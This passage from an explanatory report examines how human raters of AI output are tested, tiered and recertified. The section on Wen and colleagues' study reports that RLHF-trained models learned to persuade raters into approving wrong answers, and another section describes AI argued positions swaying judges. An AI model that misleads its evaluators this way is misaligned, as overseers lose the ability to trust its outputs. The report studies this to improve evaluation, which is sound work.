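| 10 | 2 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 200 | 40 | 20% | 15% to 26% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
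| 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

A rater who approves two of ten wrong outputs could be excellent or could be someone who approves half of all errors. If a rater approves ten of 50, also 20%, we can rule out the worst raters, but the true rate could still be 15% or 30%.

These are Wilson intervals. For a measured rate *r* on *n* wrong outputs, with *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

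The simpler textbook formula, *r* ± 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), gives a range of −5% to 45% for two mistakes out of ten. For no mistakes out of ten, the range has zero width, which would mean the rater could never be fooled. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. In their simulations, even with 100 items, the textbook interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

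If 80% of a model's outputs are right, an evaluator who picks test items at random needs about 250 to get 50 wrong ones. Making half the items wrong cuts that to 100. The most efficient share of wrong items can be higher than half, because good raters approve nearly all right outputs and the evaluator learns little from those items. For a rater who approves 95% of right outputs (*t*) and 30% of wrong ones (*f*), the estimate of *t* − *f* is most precise when about two-thirds of the items are wrong. But raters who notice that most items are wrong will probably become more suspicious and approve a smaller share of wrong outputs than they would in real work, so half seems a reasonable compromise.

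### Setting the cut score

The cut of 16 in the example was arbitrary. Exam boards often set a cut with the Angoff method, which uses a panel of judges. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes the usual procedure. For each item, every judge imagines 100 borderline candidates, people who only just deserve to pass, and estimates what proportion would answer correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each item and add up the averages. If three judges' estimates for a 20-item test total 15.2, 15.8 and 16.4, the cut is 15.8, so a candidate needs 16 to pass.

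Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Insights into the Angoff method*, simulated 4,900 panels. About 15 judges were enough unless the test was very short, and panels that mixed experts with non-experts came closest to the true cut score. The second result depends partly on an assumption, taken from earlier research, that experts are stricter. They also cite a much higher estimate, that keeping the error within one test item takes at least 87 judges. The simulation compared panels with a true cut score that the researchers had set, a check that is impossible with real panels.

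*Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it practically impossible to judge how likely a borderline candidate is to answer an item correctly. Panels judging this for raters of AI output have an added difficulty, because they already know where the error is. An invented citation looks obvious to someone who has already searched for it and found nothing, so panels are likely to overestimate how many borderline raters would catch it.

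The method used to set the passing score also affects who passes. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had six professors set a passing score for the same 250 items using four methods. The Angoff method gave 71.3 out of 100, and the other three gave between 62 and 64.5. On a 20-item test, a rater would need 13 right answers to reach 62% and 15 to reach 71.3%. A rater with a 70% chance of getting each item right would reach the lower score 77% of the time and the higher one 42% of the time.

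An evaluator who has track records for some raters can set the cutoff by comparing known groups instead of imagining candidates. The evaluator gives the test to raters whose past verdicts proved reliable and to raters whose verdicts did not, then picks the cutoff that best separates their scores. If the two groups answer 85% and 70% of items correctly, a score of 16 out of 20 is slightly more common in the better group and a score of 15 is more common in the weaker one, so the natural cutoff is 16.

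That cut is right only if the two groups are equally common among the candidates and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If one candidate in ten is at 85%, the odds that someone with *s* right answers is one of them are

(1/9) × (0.85/0.70)ˢ × (0.15/0.30)²⁰⁻ˢ.

This gives a probability of 13% that a rater who scores 16 is good, 48% for a score of 18 and 69% for a score of 19. An evaluator who wants each new expert to be more likely than not a good rater would need a cut of 19, which would exclude most of the good raters. If the expert tier is the last check before a medical answer reaches patients, even 69% may be too low. An evaluator can calculate how many good and poor raters will pass at each cut, but someone still has to decide whether it is worse to admit a poor rater or reject a good one.

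### The middle tier

Two tiers need one cut and three tiers need two. A novice can land in the wrong tier only by scoring too high, and an expert only by scoring too low. An intermediate rater can go wrong in both directions. Suppose novices, intermediates and experts are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and the cuts are at 70% and 85%:

| True accuracy | In the right tier after 20 items | In the right tier after 100 items | In the same tier on two 20-item tests |
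|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (novice) | 75% | 98% | 62% |
| 75% (intermediate) | 56% | 88% | 41% |
| 90% (expert) | 87% | 96% | 77% |

A typical intermediate rater who takes the 20-item test twice will probably land in a different tier each time. Zhang and colleagues' SILVER tier of summary raters was particularly narrow, since it included only those who made exactly one mistake on 18 questions. A rater with a true accuracy of 95% would land in GOLD 40% of the time, SILVER 38% and BRONZE 23%. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treated GOLD and SILVER workers alike.

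School tests with many more candidates have the same problem. Kentucky sorts pupils into four tiers: Novice, Apprentice, Proficient and Distinguished. In *The Accuracy of Students' Novice, Apprentice, Proficient, and Distinguished Classifications*, Mulolli, Fan and Dickinson (2025) used the tests' reliability to estimate how many pupils were in the right tier. On one reading test for eight- and nine-year-olds, about 86% of those placed in Novice and 78% of those placed in Distinguished belonged there, compared with 71% and 70% in the two middle tiers. Overall, 77% of the pupils were in the right tier, and 92% were on the right side of the line between Apprentice and Proficient. Nearly all the misplaced pupils were only one tier off.

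Ercikan (2006), in *Examining Guidelines for Developing Accurate Proficiency Level Scores*, gives rules for planning tests that sort people into tiers. They are based on a test's reliability, which is roughly the correlation between people's scores on two equivalent versions. Placing 80% of people correctly takes a reliability of 0.70 with two tiers and 0.80 with three. Placing 90% correctly takes 0.85 with two tiers and 0.95 with three. Each extra tier lowers the share of correct placements by about ten percentage points.

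An evaluator can turn these reliabilities into numbers of items. In a pool where scores on two sets of 20 items correlate at 0.5, a test of *n* items has a reliability of *n*/(*n* + 20). The requirements are then:

| Raters in the right tier | Items for two tiers | Items for three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47 | 80 |
| 90% | 113 | 380 |

These are rough minimums, since Ercikan's rules come from simulated school tests. For six three-tier tests in British Columbia, the rules predicted that at least 80% of pupils would be placed in the right tier. Ercikan's estimates were 83% to 84% for numeracy but only 75% to 79% for reading, where the cut scores were closer together. Still, adding a middle tier more than triples the work for an evaluator who wants 90% of placements to be right, so many evaluations would do better with two tiers.

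### Item difficulty and adaptive tests

The calculations above treat every item as equally hard. Item response theory, the approach behind the item response models mentioned earlier, places ability and difficulty on the same scale. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), which applies the theory to AI graders, gives its simplest version, the Rasch model. The probability that a person with ability θ gets an item of difficulty *b* right is

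1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − θ)).

When a rater's ability equals an item's difficulty, the rater has a 50% chance of getting it right. Suppose raters have to locate the error in each output. One rater finds 80% of the errors in easy outputs (*b* = −1), and another finds 60% in hard ones (*b* = 1). The model estimates their abilities at about 0.4 and 1.4. Ranking them by raw score would wrongly put the first rater ahead, since the model predicts that the second would find 92% of the easy errors and the first only 35% of the hard ones.

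Approve-or-reject verdicts need a more complicated model, because someone who guesses is right about half the time on a balanced test. Models also commonly include discrimination, which measures how sharply an item separates able raters from less able ones. If strong and weak raters do equally well on an item, its discrimination is close to zero. Such an item doesn't help place raters, and its answer key may be wrong.

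Related models can separate a rater's strictness from the quality of what they rate. Sachdeva and Boudol (*Rating the Raters*, 2026) applied a many-facet Rasch model to ratings of hateful comments. The model splits each rating into how hateful the comment is, how extreme the question is, how severe the rater is and the threshold for each answer option. They placed language models on a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. Across 33 models, those that scored higher on a general intelligence index tended to be less ready to call a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52).

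A severe rater of AI output rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so their false approval rate alone makes them look more skilled than they are. Two raters with false approval rates of 10% and 30% could be equally good at telling right from wrong and differ only in how sure they need to be before approving an answer. An evaluator can often correct that difference with clearer instructions, without moving either rater to another tier.

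Once each item's difficulty is known, a computer can choose items to suit the person. In the Rasch model, an item gives information in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of a right answer. An item that a rater has a 95% chance of getting right gives about a fifth as much information as one at 50%. Nursing regulators in North America use this principle in their licensing exam, the NCLEX. NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)* explains that the computer picks questions the candidate should find challenging and usually stops when there is 95% certainty that the candidate is above or below the passing standard.

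Candidates close to the standard keep answering questions until they reach the maximum. NCSBN, which runs the exam, reports in its *Maximum-Length Exam Rule Video Transcript* (2013) that some were still too close to the standard to classify after 250 questions, the limit at the time. No test length solves this problem, because, as Mulolli and colleagues note, the chance of misplacing someone whose score is very near a cut approaches 50% however precise the test is.

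Evaluators of AI output seldom have enough raters to estimate the difficulty of hundreds of items, and they can't keep reusing the same items for years. But they can use the stopping rule alone, with a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator starts with even odds that a rater gets 85% of items right rather than 70%. Each right answer multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.70, and each wrong answer halves them. Testing stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction. On average, this takes about 40 items, compared with 80 in a fixed test with the same error rates. A rater at 78%, about midway between the two levels, would need about 64 on average and sometimes far more.

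### Tiers and continuous estimates

An evaluator can record each rater's estimated skill and its margin of error instead of assigning a tier. A rater with 16 right answers out of 20 has a 95% interval of 58% to 92%, and one with 15 has an interval of 53% to 89%. The two results are nearly the same, but a cutoff of 16 makes the first rater an expert and the second a novice. It also puts the rater with 16 in the same tier as one with 20.

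Sorting raters into tiers discards the differences in skill within each tier. If skill is normally distributed, two equal tiers preserve about 64% of the variance in skill, and three equal tiers preserve about 79%. These figures assume perfect placement, so real tiers lose more. An evaluator who keeps the individual skill estimates can use them to weight each rater's verdicts, after shrinking estimates based on few items toward the average, or send the hardest items to the raters most likely to get them right.

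One statistical advantage of tiers is that an evaluator can measure a group well without being able to measure its members. If 30 raters each judge a different set of 10 wrong outputs, no individual's measured false approval rate is very reliable. But the tier has 300 verdicts, so a measured rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The margin would be wider if all 30 judged the same 10 outputs, since those might be unusually easy or hard. An evaluator needs only the two group rates to compare novice with expert approval, as long as not too many raters are in the wrong tier.

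Some decisions also require a cutoff, because a platform must either admit a rater to medical questions or not. It also can't easily write a different contract for every estimate of skill. A hospital director can understand "approved by 30 raters in the top tier" more easily than a list of 30 probability distributions.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by keeping the estimates and assigning a tier only to raters whose interval lies clearly on one side of the cut. Everyone else gets more items. Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2014) worked on confidence intervals for workers' error rates and used them to decide whom to dismiss. Caution is especially worthwhile when the work involves opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* found that when most methods removed more raters, they narrowed the range of opinions without getting any better at finding careless raters. Keeping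 the estimates also lets the evaluator redraw the tiers from the old scores if the cut turns out to be too low. An evaluator who recorded only the tiers would have to test everyone again.

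## Whether a tier holds across topics, tasks and newer models

A rater's tier comes from a test with specific questions, outputs from one model and set working conditions, such as a time limit. An evaluator who relies on the tier after any of these has changed assumes the rater would do about as well. That assumption is often doubtful, especially when a new model has replaced the one whose outputs were in the test.

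### Topic match

Topic match is how closely a rater's speciality fits the item they are judging. A computer science doctorate can be in chip design or cryptography, so a rater with the right degree may still know little about a given question.

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, varied how closely the questions matched the raters' expertise while keeping mostly the same raters. They hired five specialists through Upwork, four with a PhD and one with a master's degree, to compare long research reports written by AI systems. In the "near-expert" condition, the four computer scientists among them sorted existing questions into those inside, near and outside their speciality. Each then judged reports on five questions that they had placed inside or near it. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five raters wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately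 and judged the reports that answered them.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports. The table gives the share of pairs on which the rater and the AI judge favoured the same report or both called a tie.

| What the rater judged | Near-expert | Deep-expert |
|---|---|---|
| overall preference | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| relevance of the passages | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
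| whether citations support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| whether claims have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the AI judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert. The table is weak evidence for this because it covers only 60 pairs in one condition and 75 in the other. With samples that small, a gap must be about 17 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest is 11. Agreement with the AI judge also doesn't simply rise as the match between rater and question gets looser. When the raters judged randomly assigned questions, where the match was presumably loosest, their overall preferences agreed with the AI judge only 51.6% of the time.

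A follow-up found a clearer difference between near-experts and deep experts. For the ten questions with the most disagreement in each condition, the researchers showed raters 151 passages on whose relevance they and the AI judge had disagreed, with the AI's reasoning where it was available. Raters could keep their verdict, switch to the AI's or call the difference subjective. In both conditions they kept their own verdict only 15–17% of the time, but near-experts switched to the AI's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The reported *p*-value is 0.004, but the test treats the 151 disagreements as independent even though only five people took part.

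There was no answer key, so nobody knows whether the near-experts were right to switch. They may have learned from a good explanation or given in to one that only sounded plausible. Like the gold judges in the CSIRO comparison, the deep experts had written the questions, so they may have held firm because they knew what they had meant to ask. Still, a rater who resists a persuasive AI in one area may not do so in a neighbouring one.

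A close topic match doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and virologists answering questions from their own areas scored 21.1%, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). On a related test about human pathogens, the median biologist scored below 31% on questions tailored to their field. Beam, an AI model, scored 52% on the first test and 61% on the second. A virologist who can answer only about one in five such questions may struggle to tell whether Beam's answer is right, although judging an answer can be easier than producing one, and both tests use strict exact-match scoring.

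Asking raters to sort questions by speciality, as Hwang and colleagues did, is an easy way to match raters to topics. But it relies on self-assessment, and the reef scientists' ratings of their own knowledge did not predict their accuracy, so an evaluator should check the sorting with some calibration items from each topic. Hwang and colleagues suggest using near-experts rather than the closest match when the aim is to predict what general users will think, and true specialists when the judgment depends on details of the field.

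### The same rater on a different task

A rater may also do well at one kind of judgment and badly at another, although workers who passed the hard test in the cattle-labelling experiment also did well at an easier labelling task.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge for teaching videos and tests whether experts notice its mistakes. The experts gave planted errors an average agreement score of 2.73, compared with 3.85 for correct outputs. In random pairs of one planted error and one correct output, the error had the lower score 77% of the time. Yet the experts rarely revised their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's output, so measuring only how often they changed their ratings would have missed their skill at spotting errors. Someone who can spot an AI's errors also may not produce good ratings alone.

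### Raters before and after RLHF

A change in the model can make raters less accurate even when the topic and task stay the same. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters outputs from models before and after RLHF, without saying which version had produced them.

In the reading task, raters saw a question about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run their own tests.

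All the raters had passed a screening. The researchers hired 45 readers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave each ten practice items. They kept 35 after dropping those with very low accuracy, especially any who agreed with whatever the model argued. They also screened 20 students, mainly from computer science and electronic engineering, and kept ten after removing careless ones and some who appeared to have used ChatGPT.

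The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model trained on people's verdicts on this task or one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | False approval rate, before → after |
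|---|---|---|
| reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the training, although the models were barely more accurate. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a difference in question difficulty can't explain their rise. A few gullible raters can't explain it either, since 71% to 90% of raters made more errors in each of the three setups. The programmers spent slightly longer on the newer outputs and wrote slightly more tests, but the newer programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a rater wrote.

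The same people would therefore earn a different tier on the newer model's outputs. Suppose a tier requires judging at least 13 of 20 programs correctly. A rater with the programmers' average accuracy would pass 73% of the time on the older outputs and 23% of the time on the newer ones. If an evaluator tested raters only on the older outputs, most of them would keep a tier they could no longer earn on the newer ones.

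Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so their results can't show whether the gap between tiers grows or shrinks. A new model can change the raters' ranking as well as their scores. For example, one of the five experienced readers of AI writing fell far behind the others when the articles came from a newer model.

### Would newer models have the same effect?

The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and far weaker than current ones. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and also found serious problems with how Wen and colleagues trained the models. During training, the reading model was given only the beginning of each passage, which in about 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. Training could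 therefore teach the reading model to give convincing answers, but could hardly teach it to give correct ones.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had barely changed in the original experiment. The code had also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions for the programming model, but they did not retrain that model or repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check everything.

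The criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF misleads raters as much as the original figures suggest. It matters less for the validity of a tier, because raters who had passed a screening still approved many more of the wrong outputs from the newer model, whatever made those outputs more persuasive. An evaluator can't assume that a new model will be harder or easier to judge than the last.

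The effect may also depend on what the developer rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some indirect evidence about stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals agreed with one another most when grading the less capable models, whose work was easier to distinguish from a person's. Hwang and colleagues' raters agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between a strong and a weak system, but on only 55.3% of those between the two best. An evaluator who sorts raters by agreement would therefore need to lower the cut score as outputs become more alike.

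In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI did better than either did alone. They concluded that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. They also cite work by Akbir Khan and colleagues in which an AI argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger AIs, and so became less accurate.

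None of these studies follows the same raters through several generations of current models. They do give reason to expect that raters who catch errors using knowledge a model lacks will catch fewer as newer models gain that knowledge.

### Working conditions as part of the tier

The three-minute limit in Wen and colleagues' reading task strongly affected what the scores measured, because a rater would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish a passage. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. Some raters who did badly might have done well with half an hour, so a tier based on this task would be a poor guide to who should review a legal opinion over an afternoon.

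Searching the web doesn't always help. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by doing research online, and half of them also had the model's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after the research, even when the answers were wrong. The participants knew that the model was usually right, which may have encouraged them to look for confirmation. The same could happen to raters who qualify on a test where half the items are wrong and then move to real work where few are.

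How AI assistance changes a rater's score depends on how good the assistant is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people on Prolific whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average unassisted person. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5%, while the majority verdict of the unassisted raters was right on 71.3%.

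On those 280 sentences, seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 84–86% accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

A rater who copied this assistant would score 87.7% on the full set and might reach the expert tier, but would score only 60.5% on the sentences where human judgment was most useful. If raters will have an AI assistant at work, the evaluator should give them the same one during the test and report their accuracy separately for items the assistant gets wrong. The tier then applies to the rater and assistant together, so a major update to the assistant is a reason to test the rater again.

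### Certifying raters for each new model

Evaluators can retest raters whenever the model changes, so that the scores reflect how well raters judge the outputs they will actually see. Retesting also shows which raters have adapted to the new model and which still rely on signs of error from older ones.

The main obstacle to testing raters on a new model is the work of finding enough wrong outputs. A test needs about 50. If the new model is right 95% of the time, finding that many means checking about 1,000 outputs, four times as many as for a model that is right 80% of the time. The more accurate model's errors are probably also harder to confirm. Planting errors in correct outputs takes less work, but someone still has to establish that the originals are correct.

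Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* that people may eventually be unable to reliably write hard questions, verify reference answers or judge whole solutions. They propose that AI critics look for a specific error in each answer, such as a step in a proof that doesn't follow, and that people rule only on whether the alleged error is real. They tested the method on mathematics with eight language models.

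Evaluators could certify raters for the narrower job of judging alleged errors. That would require an answer key only for the alleged errors, many of which are easy to check. But as Marro and colleagues acknowledge, an answer that survives criticism can still be wrong. If evaluators counted every surviving answer as correct, they would credit raters for approving wrong answers whose errors the critics had missed, and so underestimate the raters' false approval rates.

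Even with a perfect answer key, a drop in raters' scores from 80% on last year's outputs to 65% on this year's could be because the raters became less careful or because the outputs became harder to judge. In the Rasch model, a fall in the raters' ability has exactly the same effect on scores as an equal rise in the items' difficulty.

### Keeping a fixed set of items

The other approach is to keep giving raters the same items, so any change in scores must come from the raters or their working conditions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues used the same 1,918 sentences in an early and a later round, with raters from the same pool. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%.

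The researchers attribute the rise to practice, but other changes may have contributed. Raters completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and an average of 13 across the later round's versions of the task, some of which included AI help. They may have become more careful as well as more skilled. Some may also have remembered sentences, or the weaker raters may have left. The gain still contrasts with the steady quality of the Mechanical Turk workers who did short, repetitive tasks, so a rater's tier may become outdated sooner when there is more to learn from the work.

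By the later round, showing raters the AI's search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing them its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help. Because the rounds used the same sentences, the evaluator could see that the best working conditions had changed along with the raters.

A fixed set of test items doesn't measure how well raters judge a new model's outputs. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could have kept the same score on the older programs while approving nearly half of the incorrect newer ones.

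The answer key can also go out of date. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on current Australian clinical policy, first ran in July 2026 with 142 items. By late October, its makers had corrected the key on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline. They rescored the models' stored answers and recorded which versions of the test have comparable scores. An evaluator can do the same for raters by saving every verdict and numbering each version of the item set.

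### Using both

An evaluator can separate changes in the raters from changes in the outputs by mixing a few old items into each new test. In this invented example, raters scored 80% on the old items last year:

| | Old items this year | New items this year | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 79% | 65% | the new outputs are harder to judge |
| Pool B | 65% | 65% | the raters have become less accurate |

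The two pools would look identical without the old items. Pool A needs training on the new model's errors or more time per item, while Pool B may need better pay, shorter shifts or new recruits.

The comparison works only if the old and new items cover the same topics and raters judge them under the same conditions. Raters in Pool A might also have become less careful but still score well on the old items because they remember the answers. The evaluator can check for this by holding back some of the old model's outputs until the second test. If raters do much better on the repeated items than on the held-back ones, they are probably relying on memory.

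Retesting every rater after each release may be too expensive. A cheaper first step is to have some raters from each tier judge a few wrong outputs from the new model, then pool each tier's verdicts and check for a large change in its false approval rate. If the rate has risen sharply, everyone in that tier should take a full test. The average can stay stable even when one rater has stopped noticing errors, but calibration items from the new model should reveal this.

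## Whether certification can be faked or handed to an AI

Every method of assigning a tier works only if the person who earned the tier also gives the verdicts. Raters now have a strong incentive to use a chatbot instead, because it can produce a verdict in seconds. An evaluator who wants a chatbot's opinion can buy it directly for very little, so a rater who passes one off as their own adds nothing to the evaluation.

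### Contractors and impostors in 2026

Several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) for the news site 404 Media. OpenAI's contractors include hundreds who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which said its contracts prohibit using language models and it removes anyone it confirms has used one. Cox's sources were few and anonymous, so they can't show how common the practice is. Benja (2026) reports in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* ("People hired to train AI admit they are using AI") that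 New Scientist found the practice among many people paid to train advanced models.

Another contractor told Cox that they chose outputs at random, or deliberately picked the worst, to sabotage the training. A check for AI use would miss this, but calibration items should reveal it quickly.

Expert networks, which arrange paid calls between investors and specialists, have trouble with false credentials. In October, Semafor reported that investors' demand for people who understand AI had attracted people faking that expertise (Hoffman, 2026, *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*). The networks have responded with extra screening, identity checks and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

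### How many online workers use AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise research abstracts. Soon afterwards, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the share at about a third among 168 Prolific workers given a similar task.

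Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use by 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk workers, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. They relied mainly on a pattern of copying survey questions and pasting in outside text, along with workers' admissions. They could not confirm their suspicions, and some workers may have ticked the admission without reading it.

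All three studies involved writing, whereas many raters only approve, reject or rank. Xu and Malkin's survey also included a multiple-choice comprehension question. Current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the others. Perhaps many of the suspected users pasted in AI text for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. AI use may therefore be less common when raters only click, though a rater facing a long technical answer has more reason to ask an AI for help than someone answering a simple survey question.

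### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) quotes a notice in which the company's only stated reason was an assessment of its services. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* mentions competition from newer platforms such as Mercor and Prolific. It also reports that 46% of workers used AI in 2023, but that figure is the top of the estimated range.

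Much of the research on rater quality used this marketplace, including Zhang and colleagues' search for 12 good workers among 200, the face-labelling experiments and the study of nine million labels. Nobody can now repeat those experiments with the same pool of workers. Comparisons under equal conditions, such as the advantage of a hard qualification test over an easy one, seem more likely to hold elsewhere than specific figures, such as the $43 cost of finding each good worker.

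A bigger problem is that most of this research predates capable chatbots. Hata and colleagues could predict a worker's long-term quality from the first five tasks, but that prediction fails if the worker starts consulting a chatbot on the sixth. Zhang and colleagues' endurance task lost 14 of the 26 people who qualified for it, presumably in part because it was tedious, which isn't a problem for someone who hands the task to a model. Researchers need to repeat these experiments on current platforms before evaluators rely on these methods to keep out AI users.

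### How exposed each method is

| Method | What a good result establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| credentials | a person of that name is qualified | someone else, or an AI, does the rating |
| unsupervised qualification test | whoever took the test did well | a model supplies the answers |
| calibration items | recent verdicts on those items were right | raters share the answers or ask a model |
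| track record | past verdicts were right | the accuracy belongs to the AI that the rater consults |
| agreement | raters give similar verdicts | the raters consult the same model |

Attention checks no longer protect an unsupervised test. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 experiment by Westwood in which language models passed nearly all such checks. They also had three small, freely available models fill in a test survey 600 times. In the runs they completed, the models passed every attention check on the survey's text and image pages. The survey's design made this easier, but the models were far weaker than the chatbots that raters can use.

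Raters can ruin a set of calibration items by sharing answers, even without AI. The 70% rater in the earlier example had a 24% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 items right. If a colleague reveals the answers to eight of the items, the rater needs only eight of the other 12, and the chance rises to 72%.

Sorting raters by agreement may be the method most vulnerable to AI use, because people who use the same model give more similar answers. Among the 2023 Prolific summaries, those the classifier attributed to AI scored 45.6% on a measure of homogeneity, while those it attributed to people scored 27.1%. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT agreed with itself more than crowd workers or trained annotators agreed with one another. Raters who copy the same model could therefore reach the top tier under a method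 like Dawid–Skene.

AI use also distorts the evaluation, because a model can look much better when its own suggestions have influenced the people judging it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop? (2025)* describes an experiment in which people labelled texts on subjective questions, some with suggestions from GPT-4. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against labels from unassisted people and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

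Comparing tiers won't necessarily reveal that raters are using a chatbot. In the example at the start, a more persuasive model widened the gap between novice and expert approval from 6 points to 11. Suppose raters in both tiers now take half their verdicts from the same chatbot. The chatbot approves answers at the same rate in both tiers, so the gap halves to 5.5 points, however accurate the chatbot is. That is below the original 6 points, so the evaluator would see no sign that novices were approving more wrong answers.

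### Detecting and discouraging AI use

An evaluator can ask raters not to use AI. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use it, and none showed signs of doing so, compared with four of the 50 who weren't asked. A difference that small could be chance. In the 2023 Prolific study, a direct request lowered estimated use only from 27.6% to 24.0%. Combining the request with showing the source text as an image, which made it harder to copy, lowered estimated use to 15.9%.

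Asking people afterwards is less useful. Of 31 workers whom Veselovsky and colleagues identified from especially strong evidence, only 11 admitted using a model.

Stricter obstacles can also make the work worse. Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group of Mechanical Turk workers. Suspected AI use was much lower, at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were very low quality, such as answering "yes" to an open question.

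Software that tries to detect AI-written text has trouble with determined users. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily spotted simple AI use, but their accuracy fell towards chance when an AI agent acted as the entire respondent. Adding data on the respondent's behaviour helped, but detectors have even less to examine when a rater writes nothing.

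Internal instructions that Cox obtained tell reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Speed is a doubtful sign, since the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI were slower, typically taking about ten minutes while the others took about six. That difference could be due to chance.

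False accusations seriously harm honest raters. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of AI users and wrongly accuse 5% of honest raters. In a pool of 1,000 where 8% use AI, they would catch 64 people and wrongly accuse 46, so about two in five of those accused would be innocent. The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because that would help people hide AI use. This is understandable, but it makes it hard for innocent raters to defend themselves. Evaluators should at least offer accused raters a supervised test before dismissing them.

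### Identity checks

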